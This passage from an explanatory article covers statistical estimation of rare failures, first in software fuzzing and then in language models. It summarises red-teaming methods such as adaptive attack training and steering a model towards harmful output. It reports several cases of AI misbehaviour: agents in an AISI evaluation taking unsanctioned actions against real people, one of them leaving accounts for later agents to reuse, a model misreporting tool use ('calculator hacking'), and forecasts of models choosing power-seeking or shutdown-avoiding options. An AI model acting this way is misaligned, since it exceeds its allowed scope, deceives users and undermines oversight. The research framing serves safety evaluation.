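The improvement varied greatly between programs. The average relative error fell from 850% to 14% on the database program Sqlite3, but only from 162% to 110% on the image library Libpng. By the end of a Libpng run, only about six pieces of code had appeared exactly once, so chance had a large effect. Lee and Böhme made these comparisons with the fuzzer's learning switched off. With learning on, using their count inside Mean Local reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

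Learning tends to make the plain Good-Turing estimate too low, and counting pieces of code makes it too high. These two biases could partly cancel, so correcting only one could make an estimate worse.

### Rules for stopping

AFL's own stopping rule ends a campaign when a full pass through the seeds finds no new path, provided AFL has already made about 100 passes. In Böhme's experiments, this rule would have stopped the openssl campaign after six hours, although fuzzing until the 48-hour mark found more than 300 further paths. It would have kept the ffmpeg campaign running after 48 hours, although another 52 hours of fuzzing found only about 12 more paths.

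A tester can instead set a threshold for the discovery probability. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands at most 1 in 100 million. Even if only one kind has been seen exactly once, meeting that threshold takes 100 million inputs, or about 19 hours at the speed of the JPEG campaign. That campaign had 95 such kinds after a day, and would need 9.5 billion inputs if the number didn't fall. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, considers stopping when the fuzzer covers fewer than, say, 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. This rule is meant to end a campaign when further fuzzing yields too little for the resources it uses. Like a threshold on coverage growth, it can do so while much remains to be found.

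Another proposal is to run the fuzzer until the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, then estimate the total number of kinds and continue until the fuzzer has found that many. If all kinds are equally likely, then once the two counts match, there are at most as many unseen kinds as kinds seen once. This bound would not hold in the earlier example with 1,000 extremely rare kinds. The proposal's proponents expect such programs to be uncommon and think that the fuzzer's learning has little effect by the time the counts match.

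*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both beliefs. The researchers will run the same programs with learning on and off and check whether the two estimated totals agree at the proposed stopping point. Agreement wouldn't prove the totals are right, so they will also use artificial programs in which they know how much code an input can reach. Nobody can calculate this in general for real programs. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that an efficient and exact method would solve the problem of verifying software.

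An easier check needs no known answer. Testers often record which code ran in each 15-minute period and count periods instead of inputs. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose repeating the calculation with periods of other lengths, such as an hour. The length is arbitrary, so a large change in the estimated total would show that the estimator is unreliable. They plan to test 12 estimators this way on 32 real programs. This study and the 2026 one are registered reports, which researchers publish before they have results, so the case for the rule is still mostly theoretical.

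### Many crashes, few bugs

The number of crashes a fuzzer finds is a poor guide to the number of bugs, just as the trajectory predictor's 4,394 failures were a poor guide to its number of defects. Deduplication is the task of grouping crashes that come from the same bug.

Grouping crashes by path usually produces too many groups, because inputs can take many paths to the same faulty line. Suppose 50 inputs trigger one bug, each by a different path. Grouping by path gives 50 kinds of crash seen once and none seen twice. Chao's formula divides by the number of kinds seen twice, which is zero here, so the tester has to use f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 instead. This gives an estimate of 1,225 undiscovered kinds of crash. If the tester groups by bug, there is one kind, seen 50 times, and the estimate of undiscovered kinds is zero.

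Grouping crashes by where they occur in the program makes the opposite error more likely. Two bugs may pass bad data to the same copying routine, which then crashes. A tester who groups by location would count the second bug as a repeat of the first, and the discovery probability would no longer include the chance of finding it.

Neither grouping is reliable enough to turn a number of crashes into a number of bugs. Ecologists have similar trouble with species, and Böhme cites a study in which experts comparing two pictures of bumblebees were right only 60% of the time about whether the species was the same. Software testers have an advantage because they can repair a suspected bug and replay the crashing inputs, as the trajectory predictor's engineers could with their failing flight plans. To learn how much work remains, a developer should apply the estimates to bugs confirmed this way, although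 there may be too few for a precise answer.

### Failure modes as kinds

The same formulas can estimate how often a physical system will fail in a way that nobody has seen. Suppose that four of the trajectory predictor's five failures in 5,000 random runs came from duplicate waypoints and the fifth had a different cause. Only one failure mode has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that a random flight plan will fail in a new way is 1/5,000, or 0.02%, which is a fifth of the estimated failure probability.

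Good-Turing doesn't require similar inputs to behave alike. *Assurance in Software Testing* quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave differently on neighbouring inputs. The surrogate model of the runway detector relied on continuity, but Good-Turing needs only independent draws and a way to tell kinds apart, so it could provide a separate check where a surrogate might be wrong.

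But simulators of physical systems are slow, so they allow fewer tests and the estimate is less precise. With 5,000 tests, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.02%. In the example, one more mode seen exactly once would double the estimate, and a second failure from the rare mode would reduce it to zero. Fuzzers avoid this problem by running millions of inputs.

Failure modes also have less definite boundaries than paths through code. An engineer could sort 18 near mid-air collisions into four modes with several members each, or treat each one as its own mode. The number of modes seen once would be 0 in the first case and 18 in the second. Engineers can limit this freedom by writing the grouping rules before they look at the failures. If a failure belongs to several modes, they can use Lee and Böhme's correction and count encounters rather than modes.

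Guided search distorts the estimated chance of finding a new failure mode more in safety validation than in fuzzing. Adaptive stress testing is designed to return to known failures, so each mode it finds soon appears many times and the estimate falls towards zero. In the earlier example of a proposal that never draws from a second failure mode, the first mode appears about 5,000 times and the estimate is exactly zero. The tester has to calculate the estimate from plain random tests and use guided tests only to find examples of failures.

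Tests on real hardware may not be independent either, because parts wear out, batteries run down and a hard landing can affect later tests. Böhme recommends restoring a program and its environment to exactly the same state before each test. This is easy on a virtual machine, but an aircraft can't be restored so exactly.

Sorting tests into kinds also discards how close each one came to failure. Two aircraft that pass 510 ft apart count as safe, just like two that pass 5 miles apart. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) instead extrapolates from measured differences in resource use between program runs to the largest difference that might exist. Engineers could apply the same kind of statistics to miss distances, which every simulated encounter provides, including those that end safely.

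## Language models: failure rates, prompt coverage and rare outputs

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a prompt in ordinary language and returns text. Someone has to judge whether that text is a failure, whereas a fuzzer can simply detect a crash. The measures from the earlier cases still apply, but they are harder to compute and easier to misread.

### What changes when the input is text

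A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, with no natural grid over them or distance between them. Similarity in meaning is a poor substitute for distance, because paraphrases can have very different failure rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often the open model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. The estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for a paraphrase. The runway detector's surrogate assumed that nearby inputs behave alike, so it would have missed a jump like this.

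Testers also have no agreed operational model. Radar data showed how aircraft fly, but only the company that runs a chatbot has a full record of what people ask it. Most test sets consist of prompts that someone wrote or selected because they were difficult.

The outputs are also random because the model draws each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time, so each prompt x has a probability of failure f(x), as each starting position does in LightDark. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, makes the output repeatable, but testers then see only one of the many answers that users might get.

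Finally, nobody can read a million answers, so testers usually have a second language model judge them. This judge makes mistakes.

### How false alarms swamp a rare failure

The share of answers that a judge flags depends on the true failure rate and on two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) amounts to

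flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 answers, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million answers then give these results:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless answers | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,090 |

The judged failure rate is 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged answers are harmless. Catching every failure would add only 10 flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern for content moderation. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the detections are false.

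*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends rearranging the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate ≈ (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives 1 in 10,000 again. But the correction requires a very precise false-positive rate. If the tester believed that rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected failure rate would double, and at 0.11% it would be negative. Measuring the false-positive rate to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, so people would have to label about 100,000 harmless answers. Reading the 1,090 flagged answers is less work and would confirm the 90 real failures among them, but it wouldn't find the 10 that the judge missed.

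A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for AI agents handling customers' transactions caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a tester knew that a judge caught exactly 20% of failures, the 3/N bound for a run with no flags would become 15/N. But testers can measure a judge's sensitivity only on failures that people have already found and labelled, and it may be far lower for new kinds of failure. *Catching One in Five* therefore concludes that a judged failure rate of zero can't bound the true rate without independent human data.

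An adaptive search makes judge errors more common because it favors prompts that lead to high scores, whether the score reflects a real failure or a judge's mistake. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave. One prompt counted as successful asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The model politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the automatic classifier gave this reply a toxicity probability of 0.99.

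### One model, many failure rates

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of their adversarial prompts that produce a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how many times they try each prompt. Angell and colleagues ran 313 harmful requests on five small open models, first with one greedy answer per request and then with 10,000 random answers:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
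|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a single answer is harmful with probability f, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 attempts. Likewise, a judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in the last column even if the model never failed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's rate was lower. If the rate was the same for every request, it can't have been much above 1 in 50,000 on Olmo's answers, though it could have been higher on the other models' answers.

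Test conditions matter even more for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2% (exact 95% binomial interval 4.0% to 14.6%).

The pooled rate combines very different models. One of the 10 runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

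| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The interval also assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents did so. Several of the 10 runs may therefore have a common origin, which would make the true uncertainty wider than the interval.

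The 10 runs show that the behaviour is possible, but even a precise rate would not give its probability in deployment. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, a configuration in which the models aren't commercially available. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. To estimate a deployment probability, a tester would need runs with the usual filters, on tasks drawn from real use.

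### Real conversations as the operational model

A developer with records of past use can build a much better operational model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same judge to real traffic and compared the rates. OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it now uses the method in its pre-release safety reviews, alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

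Adversarial prompts predicted changes in misbehaviour poorly. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which it collects from conversations where earlier models misbehaved, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13, about what chance would give.

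For GPT-5.4, simulated deployment was more accurate than simply assuming that rates would not change in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better where rates really changed, with the more accurate forecast in 8 of 11 categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users asked.

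Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't validate the judge, because both numbers depend on the same judge. If an accurate judge would give a forecast of 1 per 100,000 and an outcome of 5, a judge that wrongly flagged another 20 per 100,000 each time would give 21 and 25. The forecast would then appear to be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 5.

Using real conversations also reduces the chance that a model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, a detector model classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

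Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but neither source has enough conversations to show failures that occur once in many millions.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a much larger set

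*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A test may contain a thousand prompts, while a popular model receives billions a day. The method uses the fact that a prompt can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if the model's first answer is harmless.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. It is faster to choose one specific harmful answer in advance and compute its probability in a single pass through the model. This method misses every other wording of the same harmful content, so it usually gives much lower values.

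The next step is to see how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. Each prompt gets a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is its elicitation probability. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share of 1/n exceeds, so setting S to 1/n gives a forecast:

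ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Two points are enough to see how this works. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the best in 1,000 has 1 in 1,000. The value of −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a quarter less. The line predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | −log p of the worst prompt | Highest elicitation probability |
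|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 5.4% (forecast) |

Extrapolating the tenfold growth directly would give a probability of 100% at a million prompts and impossible values beyond that. The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%.

The same curve provides two further forecasts. One is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, which counts prompts that cause failures routinely. The other is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer:

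aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one prompt elicits a failure can be high even if no single prompt is likely to. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to a small sample and compared its forecasts with the results for the remaining prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes.

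The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error across settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those outside the tenfold range must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer, and the method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

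They also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, across 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instructions in the small sample had led to the bad choice, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers note that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from how it acts in open-ended tasks.

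Ten points determine the line, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast a lot. All the prompts in a test came from the same source, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt to what works. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, so extending the line to billions of prompts assumes that the pattern continues far beyond where anyone has checked it.

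### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Forecasts like these need accurate elicitation probabilities, and plain sampling takes a lot of compute when a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the proposal. To make this version, they run the model on harmful and harmless examples and add the average difference in its internal activations while it writes. This makes harmful answers much more common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

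This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme, as it can in long simulator runs. Angell and colleagues limit it by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token. With equal shares, the ratio at each token can't exceed 2, but this still allows a weight of up to 2^100 over 100 tokens. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Later tokens then have a ratio of 1, so switching after five tokens limits the weight to 2^5, or 32.

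In their tests, this method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is weakest for the rarest outputs, because they used 10,000 plain samples per prompt as the reference and left out prompts where these contained no harmful answer. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the reference contains about one harmful answer, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion, have no independent check. High estimates are easier to confirm, and plain sampling confirmed that the most dangerous paraphrases produce harmful answers much sooner.

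Other methods avoid the unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts effort towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, based on the model's internal activations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed and reaches unusual answers by repeatedly proposing edits and accepting or rejecting each one. Both estimate how often one prompt produces a rare output.

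An output can also be rare because few prompts produce it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token under greedy decoding, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method searches for the rare event among the model's internal activations, which are lists of numbers and so have distances and directions that prompts lack. Like the unsafe proposal, this method requires access to the model's internals.

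Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the answers. They create an operational model by drawing random numbers from bell curves and converting them into tokens with the help of a separate language model. Then they approach the rare failure in stages. If the goal is an extremely long answer, they keep the prompts behind the longest tenth of the answers, generate variations that do at least as well, and repeat. The estimate multiplies the shares:

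estimate = (share kept per stage)^(number of stages) × (final share that fails)

If three stages each keep a tenth and 20% of the final set fail, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. The method needed as few as 200 answers from a model. But the prompts are strings of tokens that may not resemble anything a person would type, and the estimates changed substantially when a different model supplied the tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their results reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment.

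### Whether varied prompts find new failures

Testers can measure prompt coverage by listing categories, such as topics, languages or kinds of harm, and checking how many have at least one test. OpenAI's challenging prompts covered 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour (45%) that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4. The score depends on which categories are listed. Before someone discovered calculator hacking and gave it a category, a lack of tests for it could not lower the score.

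Testers can measure the distance between prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They can then compute the gaps between prompts, as they would for physical inputs. But an embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, so any realistic test leaves large gaps. Paraphrases can also have similar embeddings but failure probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands.

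Red-teamers often use a simpler diversity score, the average distance between pairs of prompts. This score can be higher for a test set that covers the input space less well. For example, if prompts vary along a single scale from 0 to 1, a set with half its prompts near 0 and half near 1 has an average distance of about 0.5, even though it leaves the whole middle untested. A set spread evenly along the scale has no large gaps, but its average distance is only about 0.33.

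Diversity helps a search that would otherwise repeat itself, so *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* rewards prompts that differ from earlier ones. But there is little evidence that a set of prompts with a higher diversity score reveals more new kinds of failure.

The nearest evidence comes from prompts that represent real use, for which Williams and colleagues report that an automated review of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is one fairly common failure, found in hindsight. They argue that when prompts are representative, coverage depends on how many conversations the tester samples and how well the review detects problems. Good-Turing estimates suit this approach because they don't require a measure of distance between prompts.

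### Three likelihoods and the order of repair

For the aircraft systems, the likelihood of a failure meant the density of the failing input under the operational model. With language models, the word can refer to three different quantities:

| Likelihood | What it measures | How a tester gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Of the prompt in real use | How often users send it | Records of conversations |
| Of the prompt under a language model | How predictable its wording is to that model | Multiplying the model's token probabilities |
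| Of the output given the prompt | How often the model responds this way | Repeated or importance sampling |

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models. They trained an attacking model to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that led the tested model to write unsafe text. As in the search for near mid-air collisions, the reward combined failure with likelihood. The likelihood term was the log-probability of the attacker's text under the tested model, averaged over its tokens.

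When the attacks targeted Llama-3.1 8B, 39% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative method. The attacks were slightly less predictable per token than text from an untrained attacker, with an average log-probability of −3.67 compared with −3.07. Over a 20-token passage, that difference of 0.6 per token makes the attack about 160,000 times less likely.

Hardy and colleagues also used the attacks to train GPT-2, an older model. After this training, the average unsafety score of its replies to one attacker fell from 0.16 to 0.08. However, the training reward and the test results both came from the same judge, Llama Guard 3, so part of the attacker's success may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

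Hardy and colleagues argue that predictable prompts are more likely to arise in harmless use. This is plausible when they are compared with strings of random symbols. But a model's token probabilities reflect its training text, and people don't send chatbots a random sample of that text. For example, misspelt medical questions may be common even though the model assigns them a low probability, and a smooth continuation of a news article may be very predictable even if no user ever types it.

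For triage, a developer should combine the likelihood in real use with the likelihood of the output. Multiplying the share of conversations by the probability of failure gives the probability of a failure mode, which the developer can then weight by severity as before. Since few prompts recur word for word, the calculation needs groups of similar prompts. This table shows three invented groups:

| Group of prompts | Log-probability per token | Share of conversations | Probability of failure | Failures per million conversations |
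|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a news article | −2 | 1 in 100 million | 9 in 10 | 0.009 |
| Questions about medicines | −3.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Role-play in coded language | −6 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

A ranking by predictability puts the news article first, although it causes almost no failures. Role-play causes the most failures, but medicines would rank first if their failures were more than five times as severe as those from role-play.

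The probability of failure has to be averaged over the ways people phrase a request. For one harmful question, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts. One of 25 paraphrases raised the rate to 28%. If users chose all 25 equally often and the other 24 never failed, the average would be about 1.1%, so a developer who tested only the original wording would rank this failure far too low.

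The share of conversations in which a failure occurs is a less reliable guide when people misuse a model on purpose. Someone who finds a prompt that causes the failure can publish it, and the share may rise a thousandfold in a day. A developer therefore has reason to repair a failure that allows severe misuse and is easy to find and repeat, even if hardly anyone has used it yet.
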